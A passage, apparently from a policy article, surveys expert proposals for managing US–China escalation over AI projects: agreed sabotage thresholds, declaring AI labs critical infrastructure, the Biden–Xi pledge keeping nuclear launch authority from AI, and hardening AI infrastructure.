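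Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree on which AI projects would justify sabotage and how far it might go. If both sides understood that a cyberattack was meant only to stop a particular training run, the victim might be less likely to see it as the start of a war. Inspections could help by showing that a suspicious project was harmless. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments could refine these understandings through regular talks and use small early acts of sabotage to show where the limits were.

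Agreed thresholds also carry risks. Mueller notes that a precise red line may encourage a rival to go right up to it. Sabotage intended as a limited warning can also go wrong, because the victim sees only the damage and has to guess what will come next.

Rehman thinks the United States may need to declare certain AI laboratories off limits in a conflict and add the most sensitive laboratories and data centers to its official list of critical infrastructure. This could keep an attacker from underestimating American anger. But if the United States threatened nuclear retaliation and an enemy attacked anyway, the president would have to carry out the threat or lose credibility. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have backed away from many such threats in the past decade.

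In late 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping also agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, the agreement was easy to reach because neither leader would have considered giving up that power. It would prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war on its own, but it would do little about two frightened governments exchanging conventional strikes.

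Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so he would also have the United States disperse and protect its AI infrastructure until no surprise attack could cripple it. Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience for much the same reason. Well-protected AI projects would be less tempting targets for conventional and cyber attacks, which are the most likely start to the sequence that could end in nuclear war. But protection such as burying data centers could leave a frightened rival with only nuclear options, unless the rival could verify what the projects were doing.
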